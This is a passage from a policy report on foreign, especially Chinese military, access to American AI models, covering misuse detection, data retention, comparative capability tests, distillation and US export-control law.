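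Weapons developers are so rare among users that even an accurate classifier can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million users are working on weapons, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will flag 90 weapons developers and about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, so banning everyone flagged would mostly ban the wrong people. To sort the flags, investigators need to see more than the flagged request, such as the user's earlier sessions and linked accounts.

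### When the developer keeps no content

Some customers pay for "zero data retention", under which the provider discards each request and its answer after processing, leaving no record of earlier sessions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks for these customers look at each interaction separately. They can catch an openly dangerous request, but not a project that looks suspicious only as a whole. Google typically keeps customer data for limited periods, partly to monitor abuse, but customers can take steps to prevent any retention.

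Anthropic tried to restrict the practice for its strongest models by introducing a rule with Fable 5 that it would keep business customers' data for 30 days. On Amazon's cloud, customers could use Fable 5 only if they agreed to share data with the provider, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that serious misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts, so the company has to store data long enough to connect them. That is a good argument, and the life-science platform supports it. But many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule difficult, and OpenAI was offering an alternative. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compares the two policies.

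Both companies have since proposed a compromise in which automated systems look for patterns across stored interactions, but the developer's staff do not read the interactions themselves. OpenAI's system would report the type and severity of suspected misuse to OpenAI, which could then act. Anthropic's system sends its warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate. This suits a bank whose login details someone has stolen, but it would not work with a customer like the life-science platform, which would simply receive warnings about its own users. Anthropic would have to exclude such customers when deciding who is eligible.

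OpenAI planned to start introducing its system in September 2026, and Anthropic planned to follow later in the autumn. In the meantime, Anthropic offered eligible customers Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention, so for those customers it gave up, at least temporarily, the protection it had called necessary.

### What stricter checks cost legitimate users

Location checks can also flag customers in permitted countries. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received a warning about traffic from unsupported regions and tried to comply. The developer had several API keys and could not tell which one carried the traffic. After repeated enquiries, OpenAI's support team said the traffic came from China or Hong Kong. It apparently passed through one small application that accounted for about 5% of the total.

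Identity checks block people who lack the right documents. Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries but not photocopies, temporary paper IDs or digital driving licences. Others may not want to submit a passport and a photo of their face. When the checks appeared in April 2026, TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported concern that Anthropic might use the data for other purposes. Anthropic denies this and says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet legal and safety obligations.

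Access bans hurt civilians in barred countries most, including the many scientists at Chinese universities who have no ties to the armed forces. Some of them switch to Chinese models. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) says that the absence of ChatGPT and similar products has spurred the growth of Chinese alternatives. This shift also hurts the American companies and gives Chinese developers more customers and revenue.

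The country lists and the ownership rule restrict people by where they are and who owns their employer, not by nationality. A Chinese student in Toronto may use Claude, but would break the rules by using it on a visit home to Shanghai. An engineer at a Chinese-owned company in Germany cannot use it through work, whatever the company makes. Chinese nationals abroad may also be more likely to come under suspicion. OpenAI mentions writing in Chinese and connecting through a privacy service when describing the likely Chinese accounts it banned over the technology-policy cartoons, but both are common among innocent users. There seem to be no published figures on how many Chinese nationals abroad have lost access by mistake.

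Government rules can add to these problems. When a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, employers had to review which staff and systems could use the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its guidance *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, suggested that companies look for internal tools that called the models and consider disabling them until they had confirmed access was lawful. A cautious employer might find it easier to exclude all its foreign staff than to check each person.

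## How much military advantage does foreign access give?

Keeping rival armed forces away from closed models has costs for everyone else, and these are easier to justify if access gives those forces a large advantage. But a PLA engineer who loses Claude does not go back to working unaided. The engineer can open Kimi or DeepSeek instead, so access to Claude adds only the difference between the two. It also adds that difference only on work that may leave classified networks:

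advantage = s × (F − D)

F is the benefit the force would get from using the foreign model for all its work, D is the benefit of the best model the force could use anyway, and s is the share of its work it can send to an outside service.

Suppose a design bureau has 1,000 hours of programming to do (the numbers here are invented for illustration). If used for all the work, a Chinese model would save 400 hours and an American one 500, but secrecy rules allow only 40% of the work to go to an outside service. The American model's advantage is then 0.4 × (500 − 400), or 40 hours. Someone who knew only that the bureau used an American model that halves programming time might guess 500 hours.

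The result depends heavily on D. If the bureau had no useful Chinese model, the same access would save it 200 hours. Engineers can also raise s by writing general code outside and adding the sensitive data later on a closed network, as the air-defence researcher with the Taiwan scenario may have done. If neither the Chinese model nor the bureau's own staff can do a task, the bureau can make the product only with foreign access, and hours saved is the wrong measure.

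### Anthropic's tests of targeting and weapons software

The most direct public comparison is Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published the same day as the company's weapons cases. Anthropic tested several Claude models and Kimi K3, the newest open-weight model it had at the time, on writing flight software for drones and on identifying and locating people.

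In the drone tests, each model worked alone. It wrote control software for a simulated quadcopter, flew it, received records like those an engineer would get from a test flight, and revised the code before the next attempt. In the guidance test, the drone had to reach a vehicle on a road. Each model had five trials of 12 launches in each of nine settings, or 540 launches in all. The settings ranged from a brightly coloured parked car to camouflaged and evasive vehicles.

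For the photo test, Anthropic gave the models 6,000 pictures from Flickr and no search tools. For the text test, it gave the models a restricted search tool and a week of posts by each of 1,697 Twitter users, and the models estimated where each user lived.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone guidance, all settings: hits | 13% | 20% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
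| Drone guidance, bright parked car: hits | 70% | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Payload drop, still target: within 5 m | 92% | almost 100% | 83% | 92% |
| Payload drop, moving target: within 5 m | 77% | 76% | 53% | under 50% |
| Photo location: median error | 37 km | 181 km | 385 km | 384 km |
| Photo location: within 1 km | 23.7% | 18.0% | 16.7% | 9.9% |
| Home location from posts: median error | 20.1 km | 21.7 km | 26.4 km | 31.3 km |

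In drone guidance, Opus 5 hit its target about 12 times as often as K3, and nearly all of K3's few hits were on a bright parked car. The gap was modest for dropping a payload onto a still target. In a separate navigation test, K3 flew well while the satellite signal was good but ended more than 100 metres off course whenever Anthropic jammed or falsified it. Opus 5 got about a third of its flights to within five metres when the signal only dropped out, but no model coped with the hardest interference.

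In locating photographs, the size of the advantage depends on how accuracy is measured. Mythos Preview's median error is about a tenth of K3's and lower than the 151 km that top players of the geography game GeoGuessr achieve on a different set of pictures. But K3 places 16.7% of photos within a kilometre, nearly as many as Opus 5. Someone trying to find a particular person would probably care more about the share placed within a kilometre, since an error of 181 km is about as useless as one of 385 km.

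The models differ least on text, and the six-kilometre gap between Mythos Preview and K3 would rarely matter to an intelligence service. Always guessing New York City gives a median error of 727 km, so both models extract most of the information that the posts contain. But the posts are from 2010 and mostly American, so the test is weak evidence of how the models would compare on Chinese-language posts from Taiwan.

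Anthropic also had the models match invented social media accounts belonging to the same person. K3 did about as well as the best Claude models on the easy and medium cases but worse on the hard ones. Speed may matter more than accuracy for this task. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to work through a file that a human analyst would need two and a half hours just to read. A Chinese model that was somewhat less accurate but similarly fast would give an intelligence service most of that benefit.

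For a barred user, the relevant comparison is between K3 and the Claude models they can reach. The general public cannot buy Mythos, so most barred users would compare K3 with Opus 5, though some use weaker models. Sonnet 5 clearly beat K3 only at dropping payloads on stationary targets. An engineer who got Sonnet 5 through a reseller would have done as well or better on most of these tests with K3, which is free to download from Moonshot.

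Anthropic says it did not measure uplift. Measuring it would take teams of engineers doing the same job with different models, and preferably some with no model. The company attributes most of the weaker models' failures to mistakes that a human partner with web research and real test flights could help correct. If so, a skilled team would probably see a smaller difference between Opus 5 and K3 than the table shows. A state's engineers can also use existing software. Ukrainian drones already fly their last few hundred metres automatically, so an army that makes similar drones doesn't need a language model to invent the function.

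The simulation is also a weak guide to combat. Its graphics are much simpler than real terrain, which makes some of the work easier, but its camera is worse than those on some real drones. Anthropic argues that the tests are still informative because stronger models pass where weaker ones fail. That is better evidence for how the models rank than for any particular hit rate.

Anthropic has an interest in chip controls, so its claims here too call for some caution. But the company concedes that its own product was the best at writing weapons software, and that the gap between it and open-weight models "should not be mistaken for safety".

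### How far behind are Chinese models?

K3 is no longer Moonshot's best model. The company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version, in October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it improved most on tasks involving repeated coding, debugging and revision. The drone tests required the same kind of work, but nobody has published K3.1 Pro's score on them.

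The latest general measurement put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind closed models on 3 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index. K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when its weights were released, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. At release, K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

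Other measurements mostly give longer lags.

- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026.
- On the same index, Epoch AI puts Chinese models an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which came out in June, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).
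- DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in another evaluation by CAISI (2026).

The gap between models also varies widely by task, which a single number does not show. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on graduate-level science questions, against 92.9% for Mythos Preview. On translating whole programs into another programming language, it scored 41.7% against 80.1%. Both models are near the maximum score on the science test, so it cannot show much difference between them. CAISI also keeps the programming test private, so no developer can have trained on the answers. On a well-known public coding test, the same two models were only 14 points apart. Military software is presumably more like the private test, because its problems are not on the internet.

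Popular rankings make the gap look even smaller. K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a front-end coding comparison by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% in Stanford University's annual AI Index. Both comparisons concern fairly ordinary use, and models a few per cent apart on a general score can still differ twelvefold on drone guidance.

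Hacking is the best-measured military-relevant field. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the best American models badly. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 also never achieved the most serious kind of break-in across 41 test flaws, but the American models achieved it on 20.

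These cyber figures overstate what a barred user would gain, because UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. A PLA hacker with an ordinary account would face those safeguards. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so it may be more useful for this kind of work than a stronger model that refuses.

Foreign open-weight models now offer the PLA very little. By Raschka's measure, the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December and about three months behind China's K3.1 Pro. A Chinese laboratory that once adapted Llama would now get a weaker model by switching to Ergo than by using K3.1 Pro. An American contractor that has to run a model on its own machines could get one about three months more advanced by choosing K3.1 Pro over Ergo, if the law allowed it.

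K3.1 Pro is a realistic alternative only for users who can run it or use Moonshot's service. Its 3 trillion parameters take up about 1,500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. The sixteen Nvidia H100 chips that one PLA laboratory requested in 2025 have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Many closed military networks therefore probably run something much weaker than the best Chinese model. That widens the gap on secret work, but a Claude account can't close it, because users aren't allowed to send secret work to Claude either.

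### Does a few months' lead matter to an army?

A lag of three or four months is short by military standards. PLA requests for AI prototypes often give suppliers three to six months, so a better Chinese model may appear before the project is due. The Chinese users in Anthropic's weapons cases did much of their work before K3 existed, and they could probably do more of it with Chinese models now. The lag matters most when the work is urgent, as in a war or when attackers and defenders are racing to find the same software flaw.

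The users' behaviour is some evidence that access was worth having. They risked losing their accounts and being reported by describing Chinese military work to an American company, when they could have used Chinese models freely. They presumably thought Claude was noticeably better. But habit and convenience could explain part of their choice, and an engineer's preference for a tool is poor evidence that the resulting weapon is better.

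Anthropic thinks its results mainly show that AI gives groups with few resources expertise they lacked, and helps states get more done when they are limited by how many analysts or engineers they can employ. China as a whole has plenty of engineers, with the Seven Sons alone sending more than 10,000 graduates a year into defence research, but a particular office can still be short-handed. The person who wrote the microwave briefings had a team of three, and a model that reads quickly and drafts well can do the work of staff such a team may never get. But a Chinese model should be nearly as good at summarising public sources and drafting reports, so these offices may gain a lot from AI in general but little from foreign AI.

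The PLA is short of officers it trusts. Its interest in using AI for decisions comes partly from a wish to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps, according to CSET's summary of its study of PLA requests for bids. The shortage has since become worse at the top. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, notes that five of the six officers Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are gone. Access to a closed American model is least useful for this need, because a system that advises commanders has to handle secret data and keep working in a war with the United States.

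### Secrecy and distrust

One would expect a cautious military to avoid foreign AI, as Chinese companies with valuable data already tend to do. Research from CUHK Business School in Hong Kong found that firms whose annual reports use many data-related terms tend to prefer domestic models, because AI tools often send data to outside servers. Armed forces have more to hide than most companies and must follow stricter rules.

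Anthropic's cases show that some people in or near the Chinese defence sector put sensitive work into Claude despite secrecy rules. Much weapons engineering also starts from public physics and ordinary code. The rules probably stop people from sharing operational plans and equipment data with foreign services much more reliably than they stop them from asking programming questions.

PLA authors have doubts about the technology itself. In February 2024, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote that tools like ChatGPT could greatly improve command systems, but that their limited intelligence could have catastrophic consequences there. A November 2023 article from the academy lists data leakage, opaque algorithms, biased values and unexplainable answers as risks, according to Recorded Future. The article recommends introducing the tools gradually, evaluating them, keeping people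 involved and making the models' output traceable.

Most of these objections apply equally to Kimi or DeepSeek, which also invent facts and can't fully explain their answers. They reduce the value of both F and D in the formula and are little help in estimating the difference. Only the objections about leakage to a foreign company and dependence on it are specific to American models.

Some Chinese writers also object to ChatGPT's origins. In June 2024, researchers at the People's Public Security University warned that ChatGPT, which an American company developed largely from English text, could spread "Western capitalist values" through intelligence work. This is a police university, so the article is not evidence of PLA policy. However, Recorded Future points out that a model trained to follow the Communist Party line could make the PLA's intelligence analysis less objective. An American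 model might be more useful for predicting how Taiwan's public would react to a blockade, for example, because it is less likely to give the answer the Party expects.

The PLA's official position is that commanders must keep the final decision. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles in PLA Daily, its official newspaper, and found that the number asserting human authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of that increase reflects greater coverage of AI, which grew 2.6-fold over the same period. The counts come from keywords in a newspaper that prints only what the PLA authorises, so they reflect its official position. That position does not distinguish foreign models from Chinese ones, and it leaves plenty of room for using AI in drafting and coding.

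Distrust explains why the PLA would avoid building a command system around Claude, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an engineer would use Claude to write part of one.

### Hardware, data and testing

Software is only one part of a weapon. Anthropic acknowledges that materials and manufacturing equipment will often remain the bottleneck and that nothing replaces tests on real hardware. In the invented example, saving 40 hours of programming would not shorten a project that is waiting for a test range. A foreign model also can't supply missing military data. The academy's researchers complained that they had too little text to train on, partly because military text is secret, and OpenAI does not have China's secret texts.

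This argument is stronger for the group in northern Yemen than for China, which makes small drones in huge numbers and has its own test ranges. In a country with plenty of factories, a lack of good software is more likely to delay a project. That gives some support to the view that access matters, provided the project needs software that Chinese engineers and models cannot write. K3 may have been unable to write drone guidance software on its own, but China's defence industry can write it.

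### The indirect gain

The strongest argument for a large advantage is based on distillation. If training on American models' answers helps Moonshot or DeepSeek build a better model, every PLA unit can run that model on a closed network without breaking secrecy rules. McFaul and Bresnick argue that China's best models come from commercial labs, not the government, so whatever slows the labs also slows the PLA. CNAS adds that distillation uses American computers to produce the training data, which frees scarce Chinese chips for other work and makes China "an even faster follower". As an example of the result, it cites PLA Unit 61716, which handles psychological warfare against Taiwan and has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek.

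The China analyst Kyle Chan took the opposing view in written testimony to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026. Chan considers the campaigns serious and wants them stopped, but says that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and that Chinese labs have made genuine innovations. Cheung takes a position between the two, considering the practice problematic but "not decisive".

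The military value of distillation, or training on American models' answers, depends on how far behind Chinese models would be without it. If the lag would be five months instead of three, the PLA gets each improvement two months early, which would help somewhat across thousands of users but would hardly decide a war. If the lag would be two years, distillation is the most important military benefit China gets from American AI. The evidence on how Chinese labs train their models makes five months much more plausible than two years, although nobody has measured it.

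Successful distillation also makes direct access less valuable, because it raises D, the benefit of the best Chinese model, and so reduces how much a Claude account can add.

### What the developer's state gains by watching

A military user of a closed model also gives the provider information, as the Iranian user did with the naval handbooks. Anthropic learned from its Chinese users which sites in Taiwan a defence researcher chose as targets, which foreign microwave weapons an intelligence writer wanted to understand, and what a manufacturer hoped to sell the navy. The company shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate. CSET recommends sustained monitoring of public sources for early signs that the PLA is putting a capability into service. Account data can reveal a project even earlier, while users are still drafting it.

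If a banned researcher switches to a copy of Kimi on a private server, the provider that banned them can no longer see how they use AI. CAISI notes that users who host an open-weight model themselves can also circumvent its safeguards.

Watching has drawbacks, though. The developer has to keep providing the service, which means helping with the weapon, and few companies would want to explain why they had knowingly let their model finish software for attacking Taiwan's air defences. The developer also sees only the users it detects, who are probably the more careless ones, and a user who suspected surveillance could plant misleading requests.

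How much a ban achieves depends on how well the alternative model does the same task. Someone who locates people from their posts would lose a few kilometres of accuracy, and the United States would no longer see whom they were looking for. Until a Chinese model catches up, a ban could delay a project that needs difficult flight software by months. The microwave briefings are closer to the first case, and for such work the information an American agency loses could well be worth more than the help a Chinese office has to replace.

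## What do export controls and other laws already forbid?

When Anthropic bans a weapons developer in China, it is enforcing its own rules. It is much less clear whether American law also requires the ban, because export law developed around things that cross a border, and a closed model stays on its server.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the main law, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mostly cover civilian goods, software and technology that may also have military uses. The example used here to show how far each rule reaches is an engineer at a defence institute in China who sends questions to a model running in Virginia.

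### What counts as an export

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sending an item out of the United States in any manner, including electronically, is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country is also an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A release happens when the foreigner inspects something in a way that reveals the technology, or receives it in speech or writing.

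A company that sent a model's parameters to Beijing would clearly be exporting them, but the engineer receives only answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release, since the user never sees the parameters or source code. The essay compares the answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though someone could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, giving a user answers shouldn't count as releasing the model just because the user could distill it from them.

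A model's answers do leave the country, though. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the EAR define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which arguably covers some of a model's outputs. This theory fits the weapons cases better than the theory about access does, because Claude sent the air-defence researcher finished code. But it would be hard to apply, because the developer would have to classify each answer before sending it, and much weapons software consists of ordinary pieces. Some of the work might instead fall under the State Department's arms-export rules, which cover "defense services" as well as weapons.

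### Published models

*§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, excludes unclassified software from the Export Administration Regulations once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it. Posting it on a public website is enough, so a PLA laboratory can normally download American open weights without anyone needing an export licence.

Llama does not fit the exemption perfectly. Meta's licence places conditions on copies, and Meta gave the first Llama, ChatBIT's likely base, only to approved researchers before it leaked. A lawyer could argue that neither version was free of restrictions. But model weights were not on the control list when those models came out, so they would have needed an export licence only for particular recipients.

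The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the same exemption might give Anthropic "a plausible out" for its hosted models. That argument seems weaker, because a Claude subscriber gets answers rather than a copy of the software, and Anthropic refuses subscribers in many countries.

### The January 2025 control on closed weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the export control list as entry 4E091, part of the AI Diffusion Rule. *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, a guide by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that the entry excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, the teacher models in the best-known Chinese papers, were almost certainly below that threshold.

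The control would not have stopped the engineer anyway, because the model's weights would have stayed in Virginia. It was better suited to restricting developers that wanted to copy their models to foreign data centres.

Accounts differ on what happened to the rule. The Harvard Law Review essay says that BIS rescinded it in May 2025. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes a policy of not enforcing it. Rozenshtein writes that Trump dropped it immediately on returning to office, which puts the change about four months too early. Whether the rule was rescinded or is only unenforced could matter in court, because an agency can resume enforcing a rule it has not rescinded. For now, developers do not need a licence under the rule.

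### Rules about the recipient

Other controls depend on who receives the item. The table shows how they apply to China.

| Rule | Chinese users covered | What needs a licence | Does it reach the engineer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 744.21 | Armed forces, police and organisations that support military work | Items on a list, which names no AI models | Probably not |
| § 744.22 | Military intelligence | Any item under the EAR | Only if access is an export |
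| § 744.6 | Military intelligence; missile, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes | Support from Americans, including services | Yes, if the engineer does such work and the developer knows |
| Entity List | Named organisations | Usually any item under the EAR | Only if access is an export |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* is much stricter for Russia, where it covers every item under the Export Administration Regulations, than for China, where it covers only listed items. That list, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, ranges from depleted uranium to aircraft parts and includes software for developing navigation equipment. If a model's outputs count as exports, drone navigation code could therefore need a licence even though the model that produced it does not.

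The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* covers intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed services. It lists the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department and Russia's GRU as examples.

The most relevant rule for a hosted model is the eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, because it applies even when nothing is exported. Without a licence, Americans and American companies may not perform a service that they know may help military intelligence in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. A hosted model is a service, so if Unit 96941 is an intelligence and cyber unit, as Reuters reports, OpenAI could not knowingly serve it. If the unit belongs to the Rocket Force, as Cheung suggests, the ban on supporting Chinese missile programmes might apply instead.

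The weak point of these rules is that they depend on what the developer knows, and a developer that sees only a reseller's account usually doesn't know who is using its model. Once it finds out, it has to cut off access, so it could not lawfully keep serving a known Chinese military-intelligence user just to monitor them, unless the government authorised it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (July 2024) proposed extending the restrictions on Americans' support to more kinds of foreign military and security users. The August 2026 text of § 744.6 does not include that extension. So an American company can serve an ordinary PLA research institute without breaking § 744.6, as long as the work does not involve intelligence or the special weapons programmes.

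### The Entity List

The Entity List names organisations that need special permission to receive American goods, software or technology. To add one, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it threatens American security or foreign policy interests. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes this as a fairly low standard.

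The Commerce Department added the National University of Defense Technology to its Entity List in 2015, objecting to the university's use of American components in supercomputers. In 2020 it added Beijing Institute of Technology, where half of ChatBIT's authors worked, along with Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University. It has also listed two AI companies, SenseTime in 2019 over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang and Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces. An article in Just Security recommends adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

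The Entity List does little about closed models. SenseTime was already on it when it bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and Zhipu was already on it when it sent Claude over 3.4 million requests. Supplying a listed company with items covered by the Export Administration Regulations requires a licence, but on the traditional view, a model's remote user receives no such item. Just Security identifies the same gap for computing power, which Chinese companies have rented through intermediaries and foreign data centres.

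A listed company can also set up a new subsidiary. Kharon, a risk-intelligence company, found that some Chinese firms did so within weeks. The Affiliates Rule was meant to extend restrictions automatically to companies at least half owned by a listed one, but the U.S. government suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

### The gap between a thing and a service

BIS created much of the traditional view in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, where it took the position that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that the opinions remain on the bureau's website.

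In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items under the EAR. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein see it as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. Legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt, so the bill alone is weak evidence, but together with the three opinions it makes a strong case that BIS lacks the power.

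Sanctions law deals with services more easily than export controls do. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, so an American company may be breaking the law by serving a Russian user even if it could legally provide the same service to a Chinese user. But the statute behind most sanctions exempts "informational materials", and a lawyer could argue that a chatbot's answers qualify.

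### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department treated access to AI models as an export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

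Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company, without a public process, that it now needs a licence. Such letters have commonly dealt with sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

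The letter cited § 744.22 (the military-intelligence rule) and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

The immediate cause was a report, apparently from Amazon, of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon possible. Anthropic said it exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Even if Sacks was right, fear of Chinese and Russian spies is a poor legal basis for requiring a licence to serve Canadian users.

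Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, made a broader version of this argument when it sued on 23 June, claiming that the order exceeded the government's authority. Five days earlier, members of Congress had asked Commerce to confirm the order's legal basis (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it withdrew the remaining controls after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and access returned on 1 July. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts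 Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, said a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, so Commerce dropped the restriction but kept its claim that access can be an export.

The order would have done little about the weapons developers described in Anthropic's September report, who used models the letter did not cover. The people who lost access were mainly legitimate customers.

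Fable had already been on sale briefly before the June order, which also weakens the Moonshot employee's argument that the company would have had only 15 days to copy it for Kimi K3.

BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). So companies have little protection against another sudden letter, and good reason to consult the government before a release. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of its next models to partners whose names it had shared with officials.

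An executive order in early June had already called for voluntary cooperation on frontier models. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026) was still asking in October which models it covered, in *The Many Open Questions*. The label "de facto licensing" seems fair, because the framework is voluntary but Commerce has shown that it can take a model off the market overnight.

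### Contract, copyright and computer fraud

No American export rule specifically bans distillation. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House condemned the practice and previewed countermeasures, and a bill against it was before Congress. For now, developers have to rely on older laws.

Contract law most obviously applies, because unauthorised distillation breaks the terms that the account holder accepted. But a buyer of transcripts may never have accepted those terms. If Unit 96941 trained its model on the GPT-3.5 answers that Su and McMillan had published, it may have had no contract with OpenAI.

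Han Shuo, a Chinese legal writer, goes further and argues that developers cannot enforce terms against distillation. This may well be right in practice when the dispute is with a Chinese company. Chinese courts can strike out standard terms that unreasonably restrict a customer's main rights, and an American judgment is of little use if the defendant's money is in China. But even if the terms are unenforceable, that does not give anyone a right to use Claude, so Anthropic can still close accounts.

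Copyright helps developers less. American law requires a human author, so a model's raw answers probably have no protection, and developers usually assign any rights in them to the customer. Just Security's article on distillation calls it a "novel question" whether answers collected on a large scale qualify as trade secrets. A company can hardly call an answer secret if it sells the same answer to anyone who asks, but it has a better argument for the parts of the model's reasoning that it hides.

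The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, may fit better because it covers unauthorised access. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to access information do not exceed authorised access under the law merely by using that information for a forbidden purpose. Training a model on answers from an honestly opened account is therefore probably not a crime under this law. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against someone who used stolen credentials, or who returned under a false name after a ban, but they would still struggle to bring a defendant in China to trial.

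### One institute, three routes

Suppose that a PLA research institute on the Entity List wants a model to summarise technical reports.

1. It downloads American open weights. Published software is outside the EAR, so the listing makes no difference. The institute may break the developer's licence, but the developer has not broken export law by publishing the model. If the developer privately sent the institute unpublished technology to help it adapt the model, that would be an export and would need a licence.
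2. It rents a closed model through a reseller, under a false name. On the traditional view there is still no export, so the Entity List does not apply. On the view behind the June letter, access is an export and the developer would need a licence. The false name breaks the developer's terms and may be computer fraud. If the institute works for military intelligence, § 744.6 also forbids the developer to serve it knowingly.
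3. It buys a Chinese model distilled from Claude. The Bureau of Industry and Security generally covers foreign-made software sold to China only if controlled American software makes up more than 25% of its value. A distilled model has its own parameters, so the American share is probably zero. Even if officials treated Claude's answers as controlled software and valued them at $2 million in a $20 million model, the share would be only 10%. The institute has made no agreement with Anthropic either.

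The third route is the safest for the institute legally, although the Chinese developer may have broken American law to build the model.

### China's draft controls

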